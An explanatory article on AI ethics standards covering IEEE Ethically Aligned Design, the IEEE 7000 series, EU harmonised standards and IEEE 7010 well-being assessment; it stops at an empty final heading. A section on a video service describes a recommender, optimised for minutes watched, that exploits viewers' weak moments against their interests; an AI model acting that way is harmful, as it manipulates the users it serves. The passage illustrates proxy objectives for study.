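# Standards and ethics guidance on human agency, well-being and value alignment in AI

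## What do standards bodies mean by human agency, well-being and value alignment?

Since 2016, engineering standards bodies, expert groups and governments have published guidance on how artificial intelligence should treat the people it serves and affects. Under most of this guidance, AI developers should keep people in control, judge a system by its effect on human well-being, and make its aims fit human values. Some of the documents are voluntary statements of principle. Others are technical standards, one of which gained legal effect in the European Union in October 2026. The terms in these documents are less precise than the procedures. "Agency", "well-being" and "alignment" each have several meanings, and a developer can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

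### Who writes the guidance

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, writes technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). It also sponsored the IEEE Global Initiative, a volunteer group that produced the best-known early guidance in this field, *Ethically Aligned Design*. *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in draft in 2016 and in a first full edition in 2019. It gives ethical recommendations for "autonomous and intelligent systems", the IEEE's term for AI and robotic systems, and carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily IEEE policy.

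The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members and have a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also have a joint committee, JTC 21. It writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

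NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines in 2019 that put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

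### From guideline to certificate

In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A standard is binding only when a law or contract refers to it.

Ethics guidelines have the least force, though they can sound strict. One general principle of *Ethically Aligned Design* is that developers "shall adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion". In a technical standard, "shall" marks a binding requirement, but the IEEE Global Initiative offers its recommendations only for governments, businesses and the public to consider. The document therefore contains no requirements for a company to conform to or an auditor to check.

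Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a standard contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice presents the procedures that the IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternatives without a clear recommendation. IEEE 7010, a 2020 document on assessing how AI systems affect well-being, is a recommended practice. ISO and IEC technical reports are weaker still, since they cannot contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions. SC 42 published its 2022 overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI as a technical report.

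A requirements standard can apply to a product or to an organisation. One that covers how an organisation runs its processes is called a management-system standard. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023. Conforming to it shows that a company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its risks, but not that a particular product treats its users well.

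A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecoms counterpart ETSI writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not the text. It shifts the burden of evidence, so a provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. Even a good international standard does not qualify automatically. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final AI Act, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, instead.

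A certificate, unlike all of these, is an assessor's statement that a product, organisation or person meets the requirements in a document, and it can be no more demanding than that document. European law often does not require one. Smith explains that the provider may assess itself for most high-risk AI systems. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is required mainly for biometric identification.

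### What "shall", "should" and "may" commit a user to

Standards bodies give a few short verbs fixed meanings. The ISO/IEC definitions are nearly the same as those in the Electric Book Works' *IEEE SA Standard Template*, a public copy of the IEEE's drafting template. The examples below are invented.

| Verb | What it commits a user to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement. Anyone who claims to conform has to meet it, without deviation. | The operator shall be able to stop the system within two seconds. |
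| should | A recommendation. This course is preferable, and others remain open. | The screen should show how confident the system is. |
| may | A permission. | The provider may add a spoken stop command. |
| can | A statement of fact about what is possible. | Bright light can make the screen hard to read. |

Recommendations worded with "should" are not binding, but Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, warn that a judge or business partner may still expect a company to have known and followed them.

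ISO/IEC allow "shall" only in requirements that somebody can verify objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. For example, a standard for tables should specify how much load and wobble a table has to withstand, not that it has four wooden legs. The verifiability rule is awkward for ethics because it excludes requirements such as "The system shall respect human dignity", which two honest inspectors could disagree about. A requirement such as "The provider shall record who reviewed the system's effects on users, and when" is easy to verify but protects users much less.

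### How a draft becomes a standard

An IEEE project begins with an authorisation request to the IEEE SA Standards Board, and a working group then writes the draft. IEEE SA puts the draft to a balloting group whose members pay for voting privileges and declare an interest, such as producer, user or academic. No single interest may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of members must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes. A no vote counts only if the voter states an objection. The drafters must answer every comment but may reject it, and unresolved objections go back to the whole group for another round. A 60-day public review runs alongside the first ballot, during which people without a vote can also buy the draft and comment on it. The one-third rule stops manufacturers from outvoting the other members, but it doesn't give a voice to affected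 people who never heard of the ballot.

ISO and IEC vote by country. Their committees decide by a simple majority of the participating national members who vote, unless the rules for a particular decision differ.

The European route is longer because it starts and ends with the Commission. EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, is the first AI Act standard to complete it. The Commission asked for a set of standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the deadline was missed. National standards bodies could vote and comment on the draft of EN 18286 during a 12-week public enquiry, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could also comment, among them the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body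 ANEC. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was already calling it a harmonised standard in July, but following it brought no presumption of conformity until October.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a review, between those two dates, of whether each finished standard accurately reflects the law. Each standard's Z annex is important because it matches the requirements to provisions of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai compare this mapping to a contract and say that if it is vague, the presumption weakens and lawsuits become more likely.

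The openness of the process remains contentious. ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a Council of the EU presentation lists a special task group for bringing in more stakeholders. But during its enquiry, which ran until 7 October 2026, the draft European standard on human oversight was on sale from 105.20 euros, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

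### Agency over data, choices and machines

Human agency is a person's ability to make and act on their own choices, including choices about an AI system and about their own data. The guidance uses "agency" for at least three things, which often belong to different people, as when a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans.

The IEEE Global Initiative calls control over one's data "data agency". For example, an applicant may be able to see the income figure that the bank holds, correct it, and decide who else receives it. The Initiative asks developers to give people the means to access their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.

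Even if all of the same applicant's records are correct, the bank's chatbot may exploit her money worries to get her to take a more expensive loan than she came for. No data right would restore the freedom from manipulation she has lost. The EU's expert group also treats this freedom as part of human agency, and warns of systems that influence people in ways they can hardly detect.

A loan officer's authority to overrule an AI system is part of human oversight, the arrangements by which assigned people monitor a system and can disregard, override, reverse or stop it. The IEEE Global Initiative wants governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to a machine, and to adopt rules that keep those decisions under effective human control. More concretely, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require an interface through which operators inspect the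 main variables behind a decision, override the output and record what they did.

A loan officer who can override an AI system may use that power to approve an application the system had rejected, or to refuse a loan it had approved. The applicant does not control that choice. A bank could therefore install excellent override controls without giving its customers any more agency. When "human agency and oversight" appear together in a document, it is worth checking which people each term refers to.

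### Well-being as people report it and as others can observe it

Well-being is how well a person's life is going, judged by their own reports and by their circumstances. Subjective well-being is the part that only the person can report, such as how satisfied they are with life on a scale from 0 to 10 or how anxious they felt yesterday. Objective well-being consists of conditions that others can check, such as health, income, schooling, safety and time spent with other people. A well-being indicator is a measurable sign of either.

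How people feel about their lives can differ from how good their conditions are, because people get used to bad conditions. A man who has lived alone for years may call himself content. If he starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, his mood scores might rise while he sees his sister less. An assessor who looked only at mood would count the chatbot a success, and one who looked only at social contact would count it a harm, even though both had measured correctly.

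*Ethically Aligned Design* leans towards a broad view of well-being. The IEEE Global Initiative argues that the usual measures of success (profit, gross domestic product, consumption, occupational safety) leave out psychological, social and environmental factors. Without better indicators, it argues, nobody can show that an AI system has benefited people or notice that it has harmed them. Its declared goal is *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. On that view, a high satisfaction score is evidence of a good life but does not prove it.

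### Alignment with wishes, interests or norms

Value alignment means making a system's aims and conduct fit the values of the people it serves or affects, but it can be unclear which values those should be. Suppose a care-home robot reminds a resident to take his heart pills. He has skipped them for two days and tells the robot not to mention this to the nurse.

If the robot follows his wishes, it keeps quiet. If it follows his interests, at least as a doctor would see them, it tells her. If it follows the norms of the community, what it does depends on the setting, since a care home may expect staff to report missed medication, while in a private flat the same report could be a breach of confidence. The IEEE Global Initiative addresses community norms in its summary on embedding values. It advises designers to identify first the specific community in which a system will work, then the norms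 that bear on its tasks, and to expect different norms for different kinds of machine even within one community.

An AI system that obeys people's wishes can help them hurt themselves. If it serves their interests over their objections, it takes away some of the agency that the same guidance sets out to protect. Following community norms can also be unjust, since a community may well expect a husband to read his wife's messages. *Ethically Aligned Design* addresses such cases through its first principle, respect for internationally recognised human rights, but most everyday conflicts between a wish and an interest are not serious enough to be human rights issues.

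### The video service and its minutes

A proxy objective is a measurable target that a system optimises in place of the goal people care about. For example, a video service wants satisfied viewers. It cannot observe satisfaction after every clip, but it can count minutes watched, so its engineers train the recommendation system to choose whatever is likely to keep each viewer watching longest. This works well enough at first because people watch more of what they enjoy. As the system improves, it also adds minutes through cliffhangers, autoplay and videos that make people too angry to leave. The service records the same 180 minutes for a viewer who watches a film she has wanted to see for years and one who watches clips he did not mean to open and regrets it afterwards.

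The second viewer's evening involves all three ideas. His agency suffered in two ways, because the system used his own viewing history to find his weak moments and led him to choices he would hardly endorse. Human oversight would help little, because an engineer watching the system would see it working as designed. His well-being fell, both by his own account and by the hours he slept, while the company's measure of success rose. As for alignment, the system satisfied a wish of sorts, for one more clip, against his interest in sleep. If he had been twelve years old, it would also have gone against the norms of most households.

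Minutes watched won out over satisfaction as a measure because a computer can count them, and standards writers face a similar pressure. Their rules allow only requirements that somebody can verify, so a committee that cares about well-being may end up requiring a documented assessment of it. Even a perfect assessment doesn't ensure well-being, and the viewer can still be awake at two in the morning.

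## What did the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design ask of engineers?

*Ethically Aligned Design* asked engineers to judge a system partly by whether it improves people's lives, to give people control over the data about them, and to keep machines subordinate to human judgement. It made these requests in general terms and left much of the detail to a series of technical standards, some of which are still unfinished.

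### Two drafts and a first edition

The IEEE Global Initiative released version 1 in December 2016 and asked the public for comments. More than a hundred experts in AI, law, ethics and policy had contributed to its eight sections, which ranged from personal data to autonomous weapons. The committees called their proposals "candidate recommendations" because they were still debating the options. The four general principles in version 1 were human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. Well-being appeared in the subtitle and the executive summary but was not yet a principle.

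Readers sent in more than 200 pages of feedback on Version 1. Version 2 followed in December 2017 with five new sections and drew over 300 more pages of feedback. In the first edition, published in March 2019, the committees dropped the word "candidate" and added policy recommendations. The board of IEEE SA credits several hundred professionals with the two drafts and more than a thousand experts with the first edition.

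The first edition of Ethically Aligned Design has no chapters on autonomous weapons, the safety of highly capable AI, or extended reality (such as virtual reality). The first two subjects concern the kinds of system that could do the most damage. Each subject had a committee, but the IEEE Global Initiative says the chapters were left out for timing reasons.

### Endorsed, but not official policy

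IEEE SA's Board of Governors passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* to businesses, governments and the public for guidance, but the IEEE catalogues it as a white paper, and its disclaimer separates its authors' views from the IEEE's. The Initiative also warns that the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every listed contributor. Before publication, reviewers considered the IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active, which may explain some of the cautious wording.

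### Three pillars and eight principles

The first edition rests on three "pillars". The first, universal human values, covers human rights, well-being and the environment. The second is political self-determination and data agency, based on the argument that people need control over the data that represents them for AI to support democracy. The third, technical dependability, means that a system reliably does what its designers intended and that others can check this.

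Eight General Principles give the pillars more content. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Human rights: systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
2. Well-being: developers treat an increase in human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
3. Data agency: people can get at their data, share it securely and keep control of their identity.
4. Effectiveness: developers and operators provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
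5. Transparency: it is always possible to discover the basis of a decision.
6. Accountability: a system provides an unambiguous rationale for its decisions.
7. Awareness of misuse: developers guard against misuse and other risks in operation.
8. Competence: developers specify the skills that safe operation takes, and operators have them.

Some of the recommendations under these headings are specific enough to implement. For example, the Initiative suggests a button on care robots that makes the robot explain what it has just done, and secure storage of sensor data for accident investigators, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Under accountability, it asks developers and operators to register a system's main parameters, including its intended use, its training data and the goals it optimises. If the video service in the previous section had registered its system, an outsider could have seen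 that its engineers were rewarding the system for minutes watched.

### Well-being as "a primary success criterion"

The Initiative criticizes the usual measures of success and warns that a system can be legal, safe and profitable and still damage people's mental health, sense of self or ability to achieve their goals.

The Initiative recommends prioritising well-being as an outcome in every system design and using the best widely accepted measures of it. Its concept of well-being draws on OECD guidelines for measuring how people feel about their lives, and on the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A separate chapter and a later standard, IEEE 7010, cover how to measure well-being.

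The phrase "a primary success criterion" suggests that well-being comes first, but the "a" leaves room for other criteria of the same rank, such as revenue. The introduction to the principles is firmer, and puts benefits to humanity and the natural environment ahead of commercial considerations. Suppose engineers at the video service find that switching off autoplay would help viewers sleep but cut revenue by 4%. They should switch it off under the introduction's wording, but under the principle's wording they could leave it on and report that they had weighed two primary criteria against each other.

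The principle also does not settle whose well-being counts when users' interests conflict, or how much improvement is enough. But engineers who take it seriously have to collect evidence on how well viewers sleep, which a company that measures only minutes watched has no reason to do.

### Why clicking "I agree" is not control

The Initiative calls digital consent, as currently practiced, "a misnomer". Companies write their terms and privacy policies mainly to protect themselves. Consent requests are so frequent and the texts so long that most people accept them just to get to the service, a habit the Initiative calls "consent fatigue". People then lose track of where their data goes, and can't tell whether a message reflects their existing preferences or is meant to create new ones.

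Even a careful reader would struggle, because the risk often comes from combining data. Someone may be happy to share a step count with one company and card payments with another, but the two could be combined to infer things about their health or money that they never agreed to reveal. The Initiative expected the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to make data use clearer, but argued that complying with existing models of consent is not enough and that people also need tools of their own.

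### A software agent that answers for its owner

The main tool Ethically Aligned Design proposes is a personal software agent that would decide case by case who may process which data and for what purpose. The owner sets the terms in advance. The agent applies them automatically, like an ad blocker, and prompts the owner about anything new.

The Initiative uses the example of medical data, which most people would share more freely with a spouse than with a gym. If the gym's computer asked for a new member's health record, the member's agent could release basic information about his heart and withhold his cancer history. The gym might prefer this, since holding sensitive records exposes it to liability. If the gym later broke the agreed conditions, the agent could withdraw consent. The agent could also negotiate payment for data, or prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing who he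 is.

In public places, the agent might broadcast its owner's terms by Bluetooth to facial recognition cameras and other trackers. The Initiative concedes that the operators may ignore these terms, in which case the broadcast would serve only as a record of when and where the person objected.

The Initiative asks institutions to accept whatever agent a person brings, but it can't compel them, and an agent's refusal to share has little force unless institutions have a reason to respect it. The Initiative also wants owners to be able to override their agents when they decide that a service is worth the conditions. This keeps owners in control of the software, but it brings back the original problem. If a service excludes anyone whose agent rejects its conditions, a tired user can click "override" just as they once clicked "accept".

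For children, who cannot manage such an agent, the Initiative recommends either regulation or a technical barrier that shields them until they are old enough to take responsibility for their choices.

### What became of P7006 and P7012

The IEEE started a standards project for the personal agent, P7006, in March 2017. (The "P" marks a project that has not yet produced a published standard.) StandICT.eu's *Personal Data AI Agent Working Group* describes an AI that people would train themselves and that would act as their proxy when machines exchange data. Katryna Dow, who co-chaired the committee on personal data for *Ethically Aligned Design*, led the working group. The project's authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021, according to IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017). No standard has appeared, and IEEE's overview of its work in this field,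 *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, does not include P7006 in its list of related standards.

P7012 had the narrower aim of letting people state their privacy terms in a form that machines can read. The IEEE approved the project in December 2017 and published the standard in January 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The standard is nicknamed MyTerms, and InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reports a launch event in London with Doc Searls, who chaired the working group.

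IEEE 7012 reverses the usual roles by having the individual offer terms to the company. An independent, non-commercial body keeps a list of standard agreements, much as Creative Commons does with its copyright licences. The individual, or software acting for them, points to one or more of these agreements, and the company accepts one. Both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which they can use in an audit or a dispute. The standard does not cover negotiation over the terms.

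This is more modest than the 2019 agent. A short list of fixed contracts can't let a gym see heart data but not cancer data unless someone has written a contract with those terms. But a company can process a standard contract far more easily than millions of personal rulebooks, and a signed record gives the individual something to show a court.

The standard binds only those who choose to use it, and a contract needs a second party, so IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*, a programme to promote adoption, is too generous in describing the result as "full personal agency in the form of contracts". *MyTerms and the Great Online Privacy Re-boot*, by a supporter writing as hendersoni, presents the standard as a model to build alongside current practice, without persuading organisations to stop what they do now. Supporters expect most organisations to find that the new model works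 better for them, but if they are wrong, people will go on clicking through consent notices.

### "Subordinate to human judgment and control"

In its recommendations on human rights, Ethically Aligned Design says that AI systems "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". It also advises against giving them rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future.

An emergency braking system has to act before the driver has time to think, so "always" can't mean that a person approves every action. The system is subordinate only in the sense that people decided beforehand when it should brake, and can change or disable it.

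The competence principle is more concrete. The Initiative observes that operators become less likely, and perhaps less able, to question automated decisions as those decisions come to seem normal. It therefore wants developers to provide a way to override the system. Organisations that use the system should write down who is qualified to operate it and when an override might be necessary. People affected by its output should also be told what the operator does and what could happen if the operator makes a mistake.

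The Initiative leaves governments and industry to identify the decisions that people should never delegate, and its executive summary gives no examples. Version 1 came closer to naming one when its weapons committee urged technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society, and warned that excluding people from the battlespace could lead to accidental escalation. The committee was one of the three without a chapter in the 2019 edition.

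### The 7000 series

The first edition lists fourteen standards projects that the Initiative's work had inspired. By 2026, nine had led to published documents, three were still drafts, and two had produced no standard.

| Number | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Addressing ethical concerns during system design | Published 2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published 2021 |
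| 7002 | Data privacy process | Published 2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Draft |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Published 2021 |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | No standard; authorisation due to expire in 2021 |
| 7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | Published 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by AI systems and robots | Draft |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Issued as 7009-2024 |
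| 7010 | Effects on human well-being (recommended practice) | Published 2020 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | Draft |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published January 2026 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | No standard; not on its sponsor's lists |

No single list gives all of this correctly. The IEEE's overview still shows 7002 and 7009 as drafts, although IEEE published 7002 in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and mu, a mailing-list contributor who had attended some of the 7009 group's meetings, announced 7009 as "just-issued". Library Learning Space gives the dates of most of the earlier standards, and the AI Standards Hub marks 7003 as published. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a list kept by the society that sponsored P7013, doesn't include P7013 among its drafts or its published standards.

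The gaps matter for human agency because P7008 deals with systems that subtly steer people's behaviour, which is close to the manipulation that worried the Initiative. The IEEE approved the project in June 2017, and it was still a draft in August 2026. The current text would require organisations to provide documentary evidence that they had taken adequate steps against harm. P7004, on children's data, is also unfinished. IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* dates its authorisation to June 2020.

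The series has grown well past the original fourteen. Newer projects cover generative AI in business software and robots in family homes, and two published documents cover machines that imitate empathy. IEEE (2023) announced a programme that makes selected AI ethics standards free to read, so the public can check what many standards in the series require. Free access is still unusual for technical standards.

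### What the commenters objected to

The Initiative posted the comments on version 2 unedited. According to IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, the commenters included Intel staff, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, academics and more than a dozen groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia.

Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, wanted more contributors from outside engineering and computer science, such as economists and anthropologists. IEEE SA's board said in its resolution on the first edition that economists and sociologists had worked on the drafts. The 22 listed members of the committee that wrote the General Principles include a chief medical officer, an investment analyst and two people from ARTICLE 19, but none is listed as an economist, anthropologist or sociologist.

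Rivoire also thought that a single page of questions would change behaviour more than a full report, and suggested adding the question "what will we not do?" The first edition has no such page. It opens with a chapter of tables that direct readers from each principle to the relevant chapters, but an engineer with a deadline would probably have preferred the questions.

On cultural bias, the committees had already sought wider international input after version 1. Unlike version 1, the first edition has a chapter on classical ethics, which sets Buddhist, Confucian, Ubuntu and Shinto traditions beside Western ones. The effect on the principles is harder to see, because they rest on international human rights law and the document's overall goal is still Aristotle's *eudaimonia*.

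Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, objected to self-regulation. He cited banking, tobacco and the car industry, and asked the IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. The first edition calls for certification by qualified bodies, with public authorities either participating in the process or controlling it. It also promotes the IEEE's own certification programme, which is independent of the companies it assesses but not of the engineering profession.

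Emil Vlad, an engineer, gave the most detailed technical criticism. He wanted plainer wording and concrete examples of well-being, such as health and safety, and he considered parts of the guidance on design methods "unrealistically difficult" to apply. He proposed building ethically neutral systems and letting each user load the desired values as settings. He compared such a system to a knife, which can do good or harm depending on who holds it. The proposal would accommodate cultural differences, but it would also let a user turn off protections for other people's rights. Many AI systems are also less neutral than a knife. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time, for example, is already optimised for that goal when it reaches the user.

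Vlad made a stronger point about explanations. He noted that people may be unable to understand a deep neural network even when they can inspect all of it, and that developers often use AI because a problem is too complex for humans. The first edition acknowledges that some systems "may defy simple explanation" and accepts different levels of transparency for different audiences. But its accountability principle requires an unambiguous rationale for decisions, which developers of large neural networks generally still cannot give.

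## How is the effect of an AI system on well-being assessed?

A developer can assess an AI system's effect on well-being by choosing indicators of how people's lives are going, recording them before and after the system is introduced, and comparing the change with what happened to similar people who never used it. The IEEE Global Initiative argued for this approach in the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE 7010, a recommended practice published in 2020, sets it out as a procedure of five activities. Very few organisations have published an attempt to follow this procedure.

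### What profit and GDP leave out

The IEEE Global Initiative supports its criticism of profit and gross domestic product (GDP) with a line from a 2009 commission on measuring economic performance and social progress: "What we measure affects what we do".

Discussion of self-driving cars, for example, usually concerns the lives they could save. The Initiative points out that they could also change greenhouse gas emissions, the amount of green space and the quality of people's commuting time. A developer that counts only crashes and sales would miss these effects. GDP can also rise because of serious harm, as when forced labour adds to a country's output while ruining the labourers' lives. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 21 million people were in forced labour in 2012.

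Musikanski (2020), who chaired the working group for IEEE 7010, argues in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* that a manufacturer's wish to avoid harm does not matter if it has optimised its product to sell, and that only measuring the effect on people can earn trust. But commercial pressure can also lead a company to ignore what it measures, such as evidence that its users have become lonelier.

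The Initiative's answer is partly commercial. It expects attention to well-being to bring trust, funding and savings. It imagines a company rushing a companion robot to market that leaves elderly users more isolated. It also says that devices designed mainly for profit might fail to find buyers. That may be true of some devices, but the video service described in the first section made more money as its viewers slept less.

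### Four kinds of indicator

The Initiative sorts well-being indicators into four kinds and does not recommend any particular one.

The most common survey indicators include Cantril's ladder, on which respondents rate their life from 0, the bottom rung, to 10, the top. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks four questions, about life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and the sense that life is worthwhile. The Initiative warns that such short questionnaires don't reflect every aspect of well-being.

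Objective indicators, such as life expectancy or graduation rates, can conflict with survey results. A companion paper to the chapter, IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, gives the example of a place where recorded crime falls but people feel no safer, or even less safe. A company that sells AI surveillance cameras there could cite the crime figures alone and report a success.

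Composite indicators combine several measures into one number. The UN's Human Development Index, for instance, combines life expectancy, schooling and gross national income per head. A single number makes comparison easy, but a gain in income can hide a loss in health, and somebody has to decide how much each measure counts. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index gives equal weight to nine domains, so culture counts as much as health.

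Social-media indicators, such as the Hedonometer, estimate the mood of a region or group from the language of public posts. They are quick and need no questionnaire, but they miss anyone who doesn't post, which would include most residents of a care home. The companion paper describes the science as "nascent" and warns that people must control how others access and share their data.

According to the Initiative, scientists now broadly agree that they can measure well-being reliably. The companion paper treats the question as settled since 2013, when the OECD published its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being. But the OECD wrote those guidelines mainly for national statistical offices, which survey thousands of people. A developer has a harder task because it has to isolate one product's effect on perhaps a few dozen people whose lives are also changing for other reasons.

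### Letting affected people choose the indicators

The chapter's main rule is that developers should choose indicators with the people a system affects most, including people who never use it. Groups differ in what they mean by well-being, and the Initiative says that engineers often misunderstand people whose education, culture or income is unlike their own. In its example of a smart wheelchair project, some wheelchair users were delighted by the extra mobility, while others expected to lose social contact, presumably because nobody would need to push them any more. A team that measured only mobility would have missed the concern about social contact.

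The Initiative describes several ways such consultations can go wrong. People with more education or status may dominate the discussion, and engineers may claim technical questions as their own. Organisers may forbid awkward topics or exclude activists for having already taken a position. The Initiative suggests using experienced facilitators, finding allies who speak up for less powerful participants, and inviting critics of AI.

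If a system turns out to reduce well-being, as the affected people define it, developers should be prepared to change it substantially or withdraw it. The affected people therefore have a say in what counts as harm, but the developer still decides whether to act.

### The five activities of IEEE 7010

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues describe the procedure, called a well-being impact assessment, in *IEEE 7010*, a conference paper from October 2020. They helped write the recommended practice, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of it. As a hypothetical example, a company wants to place companion robots in a care home where forty residents have agreed to have one. The robots chat, play music and give reminders.

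The company begins with an internal analysis, in which it answers five questions:

1. What is the system?
2. What need does it meet?
3. Who will use it, including people the company did not have in mind?
4. Who else might it affect?
5. Which good and bad effects are likely, and what could the company do about them?

It then holds interviews or focus groups to ask users and other affected people how they use or expect to use the robot and what benefits and harms they foresee. Schiff and colleagues say this should go well beyond ordinary product testing. At the care home, the company would also talk to relatives, care workers and residents who had refused the robot. A care worker might predict that managers will use the robots as a reason to cut evening shifts, which a usability test would not reveal.

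The second activity is to choose indicators and put them on a "dashboard". IEEE 7010 has twelve domains of well-being. Schiff and colleagues name eleven of them: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological or mental well-being, and work. The twelfth may be satisfaction with life, which the companion paper on metrics lists as a separate area. AI-ALOE's *AI Ethics*, a page from a US institute for AI in adult education, gives the number of indicators as 128.

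*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) contrasts this range with other approaches to responsible AI, which mostly focus on bias and transparency. It gives the example of a developer that identifies the environment as a concern and air pollution as a specific effect to measure.

The main indicators come from established and validated sources. Some of them describe whole countries, so the company may adapt them to a smaller group. For each indicator it should record the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain and any adaptation. Part of the care home's dashboard might look like this:

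| Indicator | Source | Reason | Domain | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Cantril's ladder | Overall effect on residents | Psychological well-being | Large-print ladder |
| Anxiety yesterday | UK Office for National Statistics | Some residents fear that the robot listens in | Affect | An interviewer reads the question aloud |
| Hours a week with family and friends | The company's own question | The robot might replace visits | Community | None, as the question is new |
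| Care workers' time balance | Existing workplace survey | Managers might cut evening shifts | Work | Extra questions on evenings |

In the third activity, the company writes a plan that states whom it will collect data from, by what method and how often. The methods can include surveys and the product's own usage data. The company takes baseline measurements and repeats them after people have started using the robots. It should also collect data on people who are statistically similar to the users. The well-being chapter adds that developers need consent and strict standards for collecting and using such data. These requirements are hard to meet in a care home, where some residents have dementia.

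In the fourth activity, the company looks for trends, compares the groups and checks for unexpected uses. It should use the results to improve the robot, but IEEE 7010 doesn't fully specify what to do about a bad result. In the fifth activity, the company refines its indicators and data plan and repeats the cycle. It can report its findings internally and to the people affected.

### How a gain of 0.3 becomes a loss of 0.2

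Six months after the robots arrive, the company again asks residents to rate their satisfaction with life. These are the invented averages:

| Group | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a robot | 6.1 | 6.4 | +0.3 |
| Comparison group | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

The users' rise of 0.3 would look good in a brochure. But residents without a robot gained 0.5 over the same months, perhaps because spring came or the home hired a better cook. If the users would have gained as much without their robots, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

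(6.4 − 6.1) − (6.5 − 6.0) = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

Statisticians call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the robots, which nobody can check directly. If the home had offered robots first to its loneliest residents, for example, those residents might have improved more slowly anyway. Assigning the robots by lot would deal with that problem.

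Drawing lots would not help if the robots also affected the comparison group. Suppose the robots kept their users busy in the evenings, and care workers spent the time saved with the other residents. The comparison group's gain would then be partly due to the robots. The home as a whole might be better off, even though the users did worse than their neighbours. To find out, the company would need to measure residents in a second home that had no robots.

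The result could also be due to chance. Suppose each group has 40 residents, and the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error is then about 0.7 points, so the data would be consistent with any effect from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.5. The company would need nearly 900 residents in each group, far more than live in one care home, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

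*Use of Social Robots in Mental Health and Well-Being Research*, a systematic review, includes a 2015 study led by Bemelmans in which 71 nursing-home residents with dementia spent 15 minutes with Paro, a robotic seal, when they were restless or in a low mood. Their mood improved significantly, according to care providers' ratings. The review classes this as a single-session, before-and-after study. This design can overstate the effect because upset people may calm down within 15 minutes anyway. A better mood after 15 minutes also does not show that someone will be more satisfied with life after six months.

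### Objections to the method

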